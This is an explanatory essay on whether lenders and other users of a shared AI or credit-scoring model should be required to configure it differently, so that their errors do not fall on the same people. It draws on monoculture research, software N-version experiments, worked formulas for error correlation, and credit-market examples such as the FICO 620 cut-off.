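# Requiring users of a shared AI model to configure it differently, as a remedy for correlated failure

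## Shared models, correlated failure and the proposed remedy

Lenders buy credit scores, employers buy software that sorts job applications, and banks and online platforms buy systems that flag fraud or abuse, often from the same few suppliers. A *shared model* is a model, or a family of models from one maker, that many separate organisations rely on for the same kind of decision. Its mistakes affect all of them at once. One proposed remedy is a *configurability mandate*, a legal duty on the users of a shared model to configure it themselves, or on its maker to let them, so that they do not all make mistakes on the same cases.

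Suppose ten lenders buy the same credit score, which estimates the percentage chance that an applicant will repay, and all of them approve anyone who scores 90 or more. Suppose also that the model gives scores that are too low to people who arrived in the country recently and have had no time to build up a long credit file. Ana, one such applicant, has a real repayment chance of 95%, but her score is 82, so all ten lenders would refuse her. Ten loan officers who judged her separately might all have refused her too, but each would have had to make the mistake independently.

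### From score to decision

A simple credit model is a weighted sum. It takes facts about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments, the age of the oldest account), multiplies each by a number, adds up the results and turns the total into a percentage:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the facts and b is a constant. The w's are the *weights*, the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the scores fit the records of past loans. Ana's income and clean record bring her total to about 2.94, a score of 95. But most people with short files in those records failed to repay, so training put a heavy weight on the age of the account. This lowers Ana's total by 1.43 to 1.51, a score of 82. Large modern models have billions of weights rather than a handful, and nobody could easily identify the one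 responsible, but training still sets the weights, and they determine the output.

Each lender turns the model's score into a decision by setting a *threshold*, the lowest score it will approve. A cautious lender might pick 90, while one that covers its losses by charging more interest might pick 80. With a threshold of 80, Ana's score of 82 would get her the loan, although the score would be just as wrong.

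*Foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks, add another kind of setting. A lender can use one to review an applicant's bank statements and guide it with a *policy*, a set of written rules or instructions about what to look for or how to act. The policy often sits in the system prompt, the text the model receives before every case. Under one lender's policy, a short credit file might not count as a warning sign if the applicant has paid rent on time. A lender can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on the lender's own examples. *Adaptation* covers all of these changes, from a new prompt to full fine-tuning. A lender can also change the model's inputs without adapting the model. If it starts collecting rent records, it has information about Ana that the other nine lenders lack.

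### Monoculture and correlated failure

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined *monoculture* in 2021 as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They also proved that each user may prefer a shared model even when sharing it leaves them all worse off. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to include systems that are similar because they share training data or a foundation model. The wider definition matters for configurability because, under the narrow one, ten lenders could end a monoculture by each making a trivial adjustment to a shared model, since they would no longer run exactly the same system.

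The wider definition is based on what Bommasani and colleagues call the component-sharing hypothesis, that decision-makers who share components will tend to fail the same people. They found mixed support for it in their own experiments with foundation models.

*Correlated failure* means errors that fall on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than independent errors would. The comparison with independence is easy to forget. Two lenders who each misjudge 10% of applicants, independently of one another, will still both misjudge 1% of them, by bad luck alone. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails and divide it by the share that independence would give:

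H = P(all k decision-makers fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first decision-maker, and so on. An H of 1 matches independence, and a higher value indicates correlation. If the two lenders run the same model with the same threshold, they fail the same 10% of people, and H is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. With ten such lenders, independent failures would lock out one person in ten billion, so H is a billion. Both cases lock out 10% of people, which is a good reason not to compare values of H between groups of different sizes.

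According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, institutions' errors become perfectly correlated when they all use one model. This is true of the model's scores if the institutions give it the same facts, but not necessarily of their decisions, because two lenders can treat the same score of 82 differently. The least demanding version of the remedy depends entirely on institutions being able to make different decisions from the same score.

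This can happen without anyone copying anyone else. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a paper on groups of AI agents working together, distinguishes agents that influence one another in discussion from agents that go wrong together because they run on the same base model. Agents on the same base model can all fail on the same input at the same time, so adding another agent as a check provides less safety than it seems to. Ana's tenth lender is a check of this kind, and it repeated the other nine refusals without having seen them.

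Bommasani and colleagues use "failure" to mean either an error or a refusal, depending on the setting. A refusal is not always an error. If all ten lenders refuse a person who cannot repay, all ten decisions are correct. *Systemic rejection* occurs when every decision-maker a person applied to refuses them, whether or not the decisions are correct. Ana's case is both systemic rejection and correlated failure.

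### Two harms

Systemic rejection harms the individual applicant. If one lender wrongly refuses Ana, she loses an afternoon, but if ten do, she loses the house or business that the loan was for.

How much of this harm comes from sharing a model is not obvious. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, separate algorithms change who ends up without a job but not how many people do. They work through a case with three candidates and two firms, each hiring one person. If the firms share a ranking, any given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also one in three. They accept that separate algorithms let more people through when every firm hires anyone above a fixed cut-off, but object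 that this amounts to assuming extra jobs. The objection seems fair for hiring. Consumer lending looks closer to the fixed cut-off case, because a lender with money to lend can approve everyone who clears its threshold, and approving one applicant need not take a loan away from another. So, as far as this harm goes, the case for the remedy is stronger in credit than in hiring.

The other harm is that many institutions can fail at the same time, with damage that spreads beyond them. If a recession begins and the shared model keeps scoring people as it did in good times, its scores might be ten points too high. All ten lenders would then approve borrowers who will not repay, and their losses would arrive together. Financial authorities have warned about this kind of risk, and something similar may already have happened in securities trading. According to Hedgeweek's *China signals tighter oversight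 of quant funds and AI trading*, Chinese regulators appear to be preparing new rules after losses in crowded technology-driven trades, where many funds hold the same positions and lose on them together. Those losses are only loose evidence about shared models, though, because crowding can also come from similar strategies.

Users of a shared model can also all fail at once if the model becomes unavailable. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes an example from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from all users.

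Agreement among models does not always last. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market where language models make the choices, and prices, capacities and ratings respond. On the first day, the models' agreement was as extreme as earlier theory predicted. Whether it persisted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. If that holds in other markets, changing the rules around a shared model could sometimes reduce correlated failure more than changing the model would.

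A remedy can reduce one of these harms without reducing the other. Suppose the ten lenders space their thresholds two points apart, from 75 to 93. Ana's 82 now clears four of them, which ends her systemic rejection even though nobody has corrected her score. If the recession happens with these thresholds in place, the lender at 93 is really accepting people with an 83% chance of repaying, and the lender at 75 is accepting people with a 65% chance. All ten still take on worse borrowers than they meant to in the same months, though the spread affects how badly each one suffers. Different thresholds also don't help if the model is withdrawn, because there are no scores to compare with them.

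Conversely, a contract with a standby supplier would keep all ten lenders open if the main model became unavailable. But if the standby model's maker trained it on the same loan records, Ana could well get the same refusals from it.

### What a mandate would require

"Users must configure the model for themselves" is too vague to be a law. The drafters have to specify what must change, who must act, and what counts as compliance.

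A rule could require users to change the threshold, the policy, the weights or the input data. Moving a threshold takes a minute, while fine-tuning the weights takes data and staff that a small lender may not have. Input data is a borderline case. A lender that collects rent records has not changed the model, but its results may differ more from other lenders' results than if it had moved its threshold by a point. If the law only requires users to change "settings", most will probably change whichever one is easiest.

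A configurability mandate could require the developer of a credit model to offer settings, or require lenders to use them. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts interventions by the actor they target, in seven stages from chip designers to end users, with model developers and application deployers in separate stages. Lenders are "users" of the credit model, but in this scheme they would be deployers. A duty on the lender alone can be impossible to carry out, because a lender that receives only "approve" or "refuse" from the developer has no threshold to adjust. A duty on the developer alone may change very little, especially since vendors may already customise their product for each client, as Bommasani and colleagues note of hiring software. Fast Company Middle East makes a broader case for holding both developers and the companies that build on their models accountable, arguing that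 rules aimed only at downstream applications can make products less safe.

The most important choice is how the law tests compliance. It could require that the model have adjustable settings, that users change them, or that users' results differ. The last option is a *heterogeneity requirement*, which requires users' decisions or errors to differ by some measured amount but lets users choose how to achieve this.

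The best argument for testing results comes from Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. They distinguish five things that could be plural in a system of algorithmic decisions: the components of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision processes, the decision-makers, and the opportunities that people actually get. These usually go together, but they don't have to. In an imagined abundant society with a single algorithm and a single criterion, the top 99% of people receive a good life and a different 1% misses out each year. The decision system isn't plural, yet nearly everyone has repeated chances. In the opposite case, diverse models all deliver opportunity to the same small group, and they call such diversity "not materially meaningful". They conclude that the first four kinds of pluralism are worth having only so far as they produce the fifth. By that reasoning,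 checking that the settings exist and that users changed them is a fairly poor way to judge whether a mandate achieves its purpose.

But a test of results can go wrong too, because H can fall when lenders get worse. If two lenders fail the same 10% of applicants, H is 10. Now imagine that each lender also misjudges another 10% of applicants, a different 10% at each, so that each fails 20% in total. If their failures were independent, only 4% of applicants would be failed by both. The actual share is still 10%, so H drops to 2.5. By this measure the lenders have become much less alike, but the same people are still locked out, and many others now get a wrong answer from one lender. Bommasani and colleagues made their measure relative on purpose, so that high overall accuracy would not hide the few people whom everyone fails. That is sensible for research, but a legal standard based on H would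 also need a rule on accuracy or a limit on the number of people whom every lender fails.

A lender also cannot calculate H by itself, because it does not see its competitors' decisions. Partly for this reason, Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect the decisions and run the audit.

### Three hard cases

The three compliance tests give different verdicts on behaviour that is easy to imagine.

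| What the ten lenders do | Do settings exist? | Have users changed them? | Do results differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the vendor's default | Yes | No | No |
| All copy one consultant's template | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each tunes separately towards the same target | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

Suppose the vendor adds a control for the threshold, sets it to 90 by default, and all ten lenders leave it there. The vendor has met its duty, but Ana still has ten refusals. If the rule instead requires lenders to change the setting, a lender can comply by moving it from 90 to 90.5. The rule would also apply to a lender that had studied its own losses and concluded that 90 was right. That lender has already set the threshold for itself, and the rule would push it into lending on terms it had good reasons to reject. A duty to choose is therefore separate from a duty to differ. A definition that says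 only "for themselves" requires users to choose, but leaves it to chance whether their choices differ.

Using the consultant's template, every lender has moved its threshold from 90 to 87, added the same paragraph of instructions, and documented the changes. Ana's score of 82 still fails at all ten. Any mistake in the consultant's paragraph is now shared by all ten lenders, in addition to the mistakes they already shared. A trade association's model policy or the vendor's recommended settings would have the same effect, and asking a chatbot might too. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer (2026) in which language models played coordination games. Even when the payoffs rewarded being different, the models stayed as similar to one another as they were at the start, whereas human players spread out. This evidence is indirect, because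 the games did not involve configuring a credit model, but it makes it doubtful that ten lenders who ask the same assistant for a distinctive threshold will get ten different answers.

Separate tuning towards the same target is harder to judge, because nobody has copied anything. Each lender fine-tunes the shared model on its own past loans, which changes the weights, to predict the same event, say three missed payments within two years. The resulting errors might differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on "model multiplicity", according to which many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that contradict one another about individuals. Ten lenders could arrive at ten such models, and one of those might happen to score Ana correctly. But nothing in this process pushes the models to differ. If recent arrivals are scarce in all ten sets of loan records,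 and most of the few with short files defaulted, then training will put the same heavy weight on short files in all ten models. Jain and colleagues warn that in some settings different design choices still lead to correlated outcomes, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* is itself a study of the limits on overcoming such errors. The only way to find out whether separate tuning has worked is to measure the models' errors.

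Correlated failure is also hard to measure. Some agreement between lenders is correct, since ten lenders should all refuse a person with large unpaid debts and no income. A measure that counts shared decisions would penalize them for this. Counting shared errors avoids the problem, but the errors that matter for systemic rejection are refusals of people who would have repaid, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have done so.

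### Other remedies, and the law in force

Three other proposals resemble a configurability mandate. With random choice among models, a lottery decides which model judges each case, so the variety comes from chance rather than from users' settings. A duty to use several makers would require a bank to contract with more than one supplier, but the bank could leave all their models on default settings. A cap on market share would limit how many users one model may serve, however they configure it. Hedden and Raghavan quote critics of monoculture who have proposed "making it illegal for one company or one company's algorithm to dominate" a sector of hiring or lending.

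No known law in force requires users of a shared AI model to configure it differently from one another. The nearest rule found is in China, where the National Financial Regulatory Administration (2026) issued its *Guiding Opinions* on the safe use of AI on 18 June 2026. The document lists 32 points for banks and insurers, which the regulator's local offices are to supervise. An official said the guidelines are meant to prevent and control risks from AI as well as to regulate its use (China Daily, 2026).

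Point 14, the most relevant to this subject, tells institutions to deal effectively with the risk that investment strategies converge and amplify market swings. This is a risk of simultaneous failure, and the regulator makes the user responsible for addressing it, but does not say how. A bank could change its model's settings, limit the size of its positions, or do something else, and the document does not set a measure of how different its strategy has to be. Point 14 also does not cover lending, including cases where every bank refuses the same person.

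Other points concern related remedies. Under points 18 and 19, institutions must manage concentration among their outside suppliers and avoid depending too heavily on particular technology services. For high-risk uses such as credit approval, point 17 requires a backup system or a manual procedure, which would help if a model became unavailable. When AI takes part in key decisions that affect customers' rights or finances, point 22 requires banks to keep the original data and a record of which thresholds the case triggered. The regulator gives accountability as the purpose, but these records could also be useful for a mandate, because an auditor who had them from every bank could see how far the banks' settings actually differ.

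The regulator promotes the reuse of AI applications across the industry and asks large institutions to share their technology and experience with smaller ones (point 7). It also supports joint datasets (point 10). This helps small banks, which can seldom afford to build such things alone. If the component-sharing hypothesis is right, this sharing will also make the banks' mistakes more alike. None of the 32 points requires a bank that adopts a larger bank's model to change its threshold, policy or weights.

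## How much thresholds, policies and weights can change correlation

### Thresholds

Suppose five lenders use the same credit score, scaled by rank from 0 to 1 so that 20% of loan applicants score below 0.20, 30% score below 0.30, and so on. Each lender refuses everyone below its own cut-off. If all five set the cut-off at 0.30, they refuse the same 30% of applicants. If they choose 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 instead, they still refuse 30% on average, but only the 20% who score below 0.20 are refused by all five.

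This helps a third of the people who had no lender, but independent scores would help far more. If each lender used its own score, unrelated to the others, the share of people refused by all five would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.0021, or about 0.2%.

The gap is so large because the lenders share a score. Anyone who scores below 0.20 also scores below 0.25, so the lender at 0.25 refuses everyone the lender at 0.20 refuses, and some others. The most lenient lender therefore determines how many people have no lender. The other four could all move to 0.21, or to 0.60, and the share refused by all five would still be 20%. If a mandate led four lenders to move from 0.30 to different, stricter thresholds while the fifth stayed at 0.30, 30% of people would still have no lender.

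No arrangement with the same refusal rates could make the lenders' refusals overlap more. The five lenders can't all refuse more people than the most lenient one does, and with a shared score, everyone the most lenient lender refuses is also refused by the other four. H, the ratio of joint refusals to the number expected if lenders decided independently, falls only from 123 to 95 when the lenders spread out their cut-offs.

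Now suppose an error lowers every score by 0.1. Each lender refuses another 10% of the population, whatever its cut-off. The lender at 0.20 now refuses 30%, and the lender at 0.40 refuses 50%. Spreading out the cut-offs changes who is wrongly refused, but the lenders still make the same total number of wrong refusals, and still make them at the same time. With all five cut-offs at 0.30, people whose correct scores lie between 0.30 and 0.40 get five wrong refusals each. With the cut-offs spread out, the wrong refusals fall on people whose correct scores lie between 0.20 and 0.50, and nobody gets more than two.

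### Weights

Changing the weights can put two applicants in a different order, which moving a threshold can't do. Suppose lender A's score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and lender B's score is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the same two facts about the applicant. If the two facts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the scores is

r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

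Suppose A uses the weights (0.6, 0.4) and B uses (0.4, 0.6). The correlation between their scores is then r = 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. The scores are nearly the same, although the lenders disagree about which fact matters more. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each lender refuses the lower half of its applicants, B refuses 87% of the people whom A refuses, compared with 50% if the scores were independent.

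More extreme weights work better. With (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the correlation drops to 0.22, but then each lender makes almost no use of one of the facts. Real inputs also tend to move together, as income and missed payments do. To allow for this, the general formula includes the covariances between inputs:

r = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the lists of weights, and Σ is the table of the inputs' variances and covariances. If the two facts correlate at 0.5, the correlation of 0.92 rises to 0.97 and the correlation of 0.22 rises to 0.65.

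A lender can change the weights without changing the order of its applicants, for example by doubling every weight or adding a constant to the total. Such a change has at most the effect of a new threshold, but a lender that doubled every weight could still truthfully tell a regulator that it had altered all of them.

Errors can also be more strongly correlated than the scores themselves. Suppose a fault at a credit bureau lowers x₁ by 10 points for some applicants. A's score for them falls by 6 points and B's falls by 4. B's error is always two thirds of A's, so the errors have a correlation of exactly 1. The correlation is still 1 with the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), although B's score then falls by only 1 point. The weights determine only how large each lender's error is. To avoid the error altogether, a lender has to give the input no weight or get the same fact from another source.

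A large model first turns a document into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last stage weights these numbers to produce an output. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) describe trading agents this way and prove that the gap between two agents' forecasts has an upper limit, which depends on how much their final weights and their representations differ. If the agents share a representation, their forecasts can differ only if their final weights do. Qiu and Han worry that such agents may seem diverse in normal times but stop disagreeing under stress. They derive this from a model of a market, and its importance in real markets is still a hypothesis.

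The part about shared representations follows from simple algebra, though. If the representation gives the same numbers to a rent payment and a gift to a friend, no choice of final weights can separate them. Ten lenders could each retrain the last stage of the model on their own loans, and still none could tell that Ana, the recent arrival with the short credit file, pays her rent on time.

A lender could retrain the whole model, including the representation, but it would still be training on the same records. *Monoculture Robust Learning* separates errors that come from randomness in training from errors that come from the data. If some training runs judge a person correctly and others don't, a separate run for each lender makes it less likely that every lender gets that person wrong. More runs don't help much if the shared data contain nobody like that person.

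Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can only learn about from examples. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If ten lenders all train on that sample, the chance that all ten lack examples of the group is also 37%. If each lender has its own independent sample of 1,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. A shared sample would need about 4,600 records to bring the chance down to 1%. So for this group, how the lenders train matters less than whether they train on different people.

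### Policies

A policy consists of text, so there is no simple formula for the effect of changing it. But one can check whether the new text changes the order of the applicants. Here are three people whom a foundation model might score under three policies:

| Applicant | Original policy | "Be more cautious" | "Ignore a short file if the applicant pays rent on time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: long file, one missed payment | 88 | 78 | 88 |
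| Ana: short file, pays rent on time | 82 | 72 | 95 |
| Carl: short file, no rent records | 80 | 70 | 80 |

The instruction to be cautious takes ten points off every applicant's score without changing their order, so it has the same effect as raising the cut-off by ten points. A lender that adds it and sets its cut-off at 75 makes the same decisions as a lender with the original policy and a cut-off of 85. Both approve Ben and refuse Ana and Carl. But the rent rule puts Ana above Ben, which corrects the model's mistake about her. It will probably also cause new mistakes, for instance about people who pay their rent on time by borrowing from friends. A lender that adds this rule is therefore wrong about different people, so its errors correlate less with those of the other lenders.

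A rule can use only the information the model extracts. If Ana pays her landlord by bank transfer and the model classifies the payments as gifts, the rent rule never applies to her, at this lender or at any other that uses the same model with its own rent rule. Rewriting the rule doesn't correct the classification.

A policy can protect a lender from a model's mistake by leaving out the fact the model gets wrong. Suppose the model mistakes some payments to a charity lottery for heavy gambling. A lender whose policy counts gambling against applicants will wrongly refuse these people, but a lender whose policy ignores gambling will be unaffected. Ignoring a fact is like giving a corrupted input a weight of zero. It has the same drawback, because the lender also loses useful information when the model gets the fact right.

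### What averaging cannot remove

A deposit insurer, or anyone else who bears the losses of many lenders at once, cares about the lenders' average error. Suppose each of N lenders makes an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of rσ², and taking the average divides the total by N²:

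Var(average) = (Nσ² + N(N−1)rσ²) / N² = rσ² + (1−r)σ²/N

The second term shrinks as the number of lenders, N, grows. The first term, the *common-shock floor*, is the part of the total risk that comes from a shared component, and it doesn't depend on N.

For example, suppose each lender's error is the sum of a shared error with a standard deviation of 6 points and an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 36 and 16, so the correlation between two lenders' errors is r = 36/52 = 0.69. A single lender has a typical error of √52, or 7.2 points. Averaging over ten lenders reduces this to √(36 + 1.6), or 6.1 points, and averaging over a hundred reduces it only slightly further, to just above 6.

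The same formula gives the *effective number*, the number of independent lenders whose average would be as reliable. Independent lenders would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

As N grows, the effective number of lenders approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. Ten lenders count as 1.1 at a correlation of 0.92, 1.4 at 0.70, 2.2 at 0.40 and 5.3 at 0.10. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the correlation is already low, and a mandate that lowered it from 0.92 to 0.70 would achieve very little. The refusals of the five lenders with spread-out cut-offs correlate at 0.79 on average, so those five count as 1.2 lenders.

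Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found the same for language models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They measured an error correlation of 0.70 between copies of one model, and the effective number of independent copies stayed near 1.4 whether they used five copies or forty.

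### Deliberately different programs

Ana needs only one lender to judge her correctly, so she is concerned with the chance that all of them fail together. Software engineers have studied joint failure for decades because they hoped to make aircraft and nuclear plants safer by having separate teams write the same program. This method, *N-version programming*, runs all the versions at once. Some systems use the majority output, while in others, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, one working version is enough. Advocates of the method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

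Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption is almost always wrong. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on the input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

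The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often than they would if independent, even though neither team copied the other, because inputs that make one program fail are likely to make the other fail too.

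Removing the extra failures can take many more versions. For one plausible spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority-vote system would need seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula gave five. Adding versions can even make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote among three of them is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 is wrong about 83% of the time.

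Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

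An example with two kinds of cases makes the difference visible. Say half of all loan applicants have short files and the other half have irregular incomes. Lender A's method misjudges 18% of the people with short files and 2% of those with irregular incomes, which is 10% overall. The second lender also misjudges 10% overall, but its mistakes can fall in different places:

| Second lender's method | Misjudges, short files | Misjudges, irregular incomes | Both lenders wrong |
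|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 18% | 2% | 1.64% |
| Somewhat different | 14% | 6% | 1.32% |
| Opposite strengths | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |

If the two lenders failed independently, they would fail together 1% of the time. The top row is Eckhardt and Lee's case, in which the two lenders trained separately but still fail together more often than that. The bottom row is the best case in Littlewood and Miller's theory, with a covariance of −0.64 percentage points. The middle row seems the most realistic. There, using different methods reduces joint failures, but they remain more common than under independence.

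This modest benefit isn't guaranteed. If both lenders used the method from the middle row, they would both be wrong in only 1.16% of cases, because its mistakes are more evenly spread. Mixing two methods always does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs, but it may not beat the better of those pairs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that a very different method may be worse, and can fail so often that the mixed pair does worse than two programs by the good method. They saw no way to justify assuming the negative covariance in a real application.

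### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

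Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that earlier work had tested heavily. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

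The shared mistakes were subtle. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Refusals nest in the same way when users set different thresholds on a shared score, but these two programs had no code in common.

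The programmers were students, but Knight and Leveson point out that the participant with the most experience of this kind of software also wrote a program with several faults that appeared in other participants' programs. They caution that the result may not extend to other tasks, because they tested only one small program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students and again found overlapping failures.

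The data from the experiment don't support the common conclusion that different versions are useless. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) examines every possible pair made up of one program from each university. On average, both programs in a pair failed on the same case 30 times more often than independence would predict, but still 64 times less often than the average single program failed. For someone in Ana's position, the factor of 64 matters more because it measures how much a second, separately made judgement helps.

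Pairs also varied widely around the average. Of the 162 pairs, only 36 had positively correlated failures. In another 54, both programs were faulty but never failed on the same case, and in the remaining 72, at least one program never failed. Nobody could have predicted from the way the students worked which group a pair would fall into, which is one more reason for a regulator to measure errors directly.

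These programs shared a specification but no code or training data. Ten lenders that adapt one model all start with that model's code and training data, so their improvement would probably be smaller.

### What a mandate would have to change

A lender can move its cut-off, rescale its weights or tell the model to be cautious without changing how it ranks applicants. A regulator could detect this by running the same test applicants through every lender's system and comparing the rankings. If two rankings are identical, the lenders differ only in their thresholds, even if their paperwork describes other differences. Different rankings are a better sign but don't prove that the lenders' errors differ, because a fault in a shared input can still affect both.

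To make the errors differ, a mandate would have to change where they come from. That means different information about the applicants, different training records, or methods that have trouble with different people. The difference also has to be large. Suppose each lender combines the shared score with an estimate from its own data, for example from rent records. Let the two be equally accurate, and let all their errors be independent of one another. If the shared score has weight w and the lender's own estimate has weight 1 − w, any two lenders' errors correlate at w² / (w² + (1−w)²). For ten lenders, this gives:

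| Weight on the lender's own data | Error correlation | Effective number of lenders | Each lender's error variance (shared score alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 5.3 | 0.63 |

A lender that gives its own data a weight of 10% has arguably configured the model for itself, but its errors are almost the same as everyone else's. Raising the weight to 50% reduces the correlation and also makes the lender's own judgements more accurate, because they combine two sources. Above 50%, the correlation keeps falling but each lender's accuracy gets worse. A lender that cares only about its own results would therefore stop at 50%, where ten lenders are still equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. If there is a case for compulsion, it is for weights above 50%, which lenders have a real reason to resist.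 A lender's own data are also rarely as accurate as this example assumes, and if they are less accurate, the lender will want to stop at a lower weight.

Requiring lenders to use different methods has a similar drawback. Popov and colleagues compare forcing two teams to use different methods with letting each team choose. Suppose a program written by method A has a 10% chance of missing the required standard, and one written by method B has a 20% chance. With one program of each kind, the chance that both miss it is 2%. If each team picks a method by tossing a coin, the chance is 2.25%, so requiring different methods helps a little. But if both teams know that A is better and choose it, the chance is 1%, and forcing one of them to use B doubles it. This calculation leaves out any benefit from the two methods failing on different cases, which would have to outweigh that increase. The rule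 is therefore safest where nobody knows which method is best, and riskiest where lenders have converged on one model because it is better than the others.

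## Credit scoring: one score, many lenders' cut-offs

Lenders have used the same credit scores for decades, and each lender can in principle choose its own cut-off. In the US mortgage market, a great many chose 620. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, and Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, disagree about how this happened, but both trace it to the companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

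### General scores and lenders' own scorecards

The number 620 is a FICO score. Fair Isaac Corporation, known as FICO, licenses its scoring software to the three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The bureaus run the software on their records of people's borrowing and sell the scores to lenders. FICO says more than 90% of top lenders use its scores.

A FICO score ranks people by their chance of having a credit problem, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. Unlike the simple model that scored Ana, FICO uses only credit history, not income or assets. Mortgages last much longer than two years, so the score doesn't quite measure the risk that matters to a mortgage lender. Keys and colleagues cite research from Freddie Mac, one of the two largest buyers of US mortgages,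 in which the score's predictive power fell by about 25% over a window of three to five years.

A lender can also build its own scorecard, a model trained on its past customers to predict the outcome it cares about. The scorecard can include facts the bureaus don't have, such as income or the size of the deposit. Its errors should therefore differ from those of a general score, but perhaps less than one might hope, for two reasons. First, many in-house systems use the general score as an input, as Bubb and Kaufman note of the programs that competed with the mortgage industry's standard software. Second, a lender usually has repayment records only for people it accepted, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out. If ten lenders have all turned away most people who score below 620, all ten scorecards lack data on how such people would have repaid.

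Small lenders often can't afford a scorecard. A lender that relies on a general score can't change the score's weights, but it still controls the cut-off, the interest rate at each score, how closely it investigates doubtful cases, and which other facts can make up for a low score. According to *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, the choice of cut-off may reflect a lender's appetite for risk, its products, market conditions and supervisors' requirements. Most of these vary between lenders, so the cut-offs probably do too.

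### The 620 cut-off

Many lenders sell their mortgages soon after making them. The buyers usually bundle the loans and sell investors a claim on the repayments, which is called *securitization*. Keys and colleagues tested whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. They compared borrowers with credit scores just above 620 to those just below. Someone with a score of 621 is almost exactly as risky as someone with 619, and the number of people in the population with each score changes smoothly. A sudden change in lending at 620 therefore has to come from lenders or investors.

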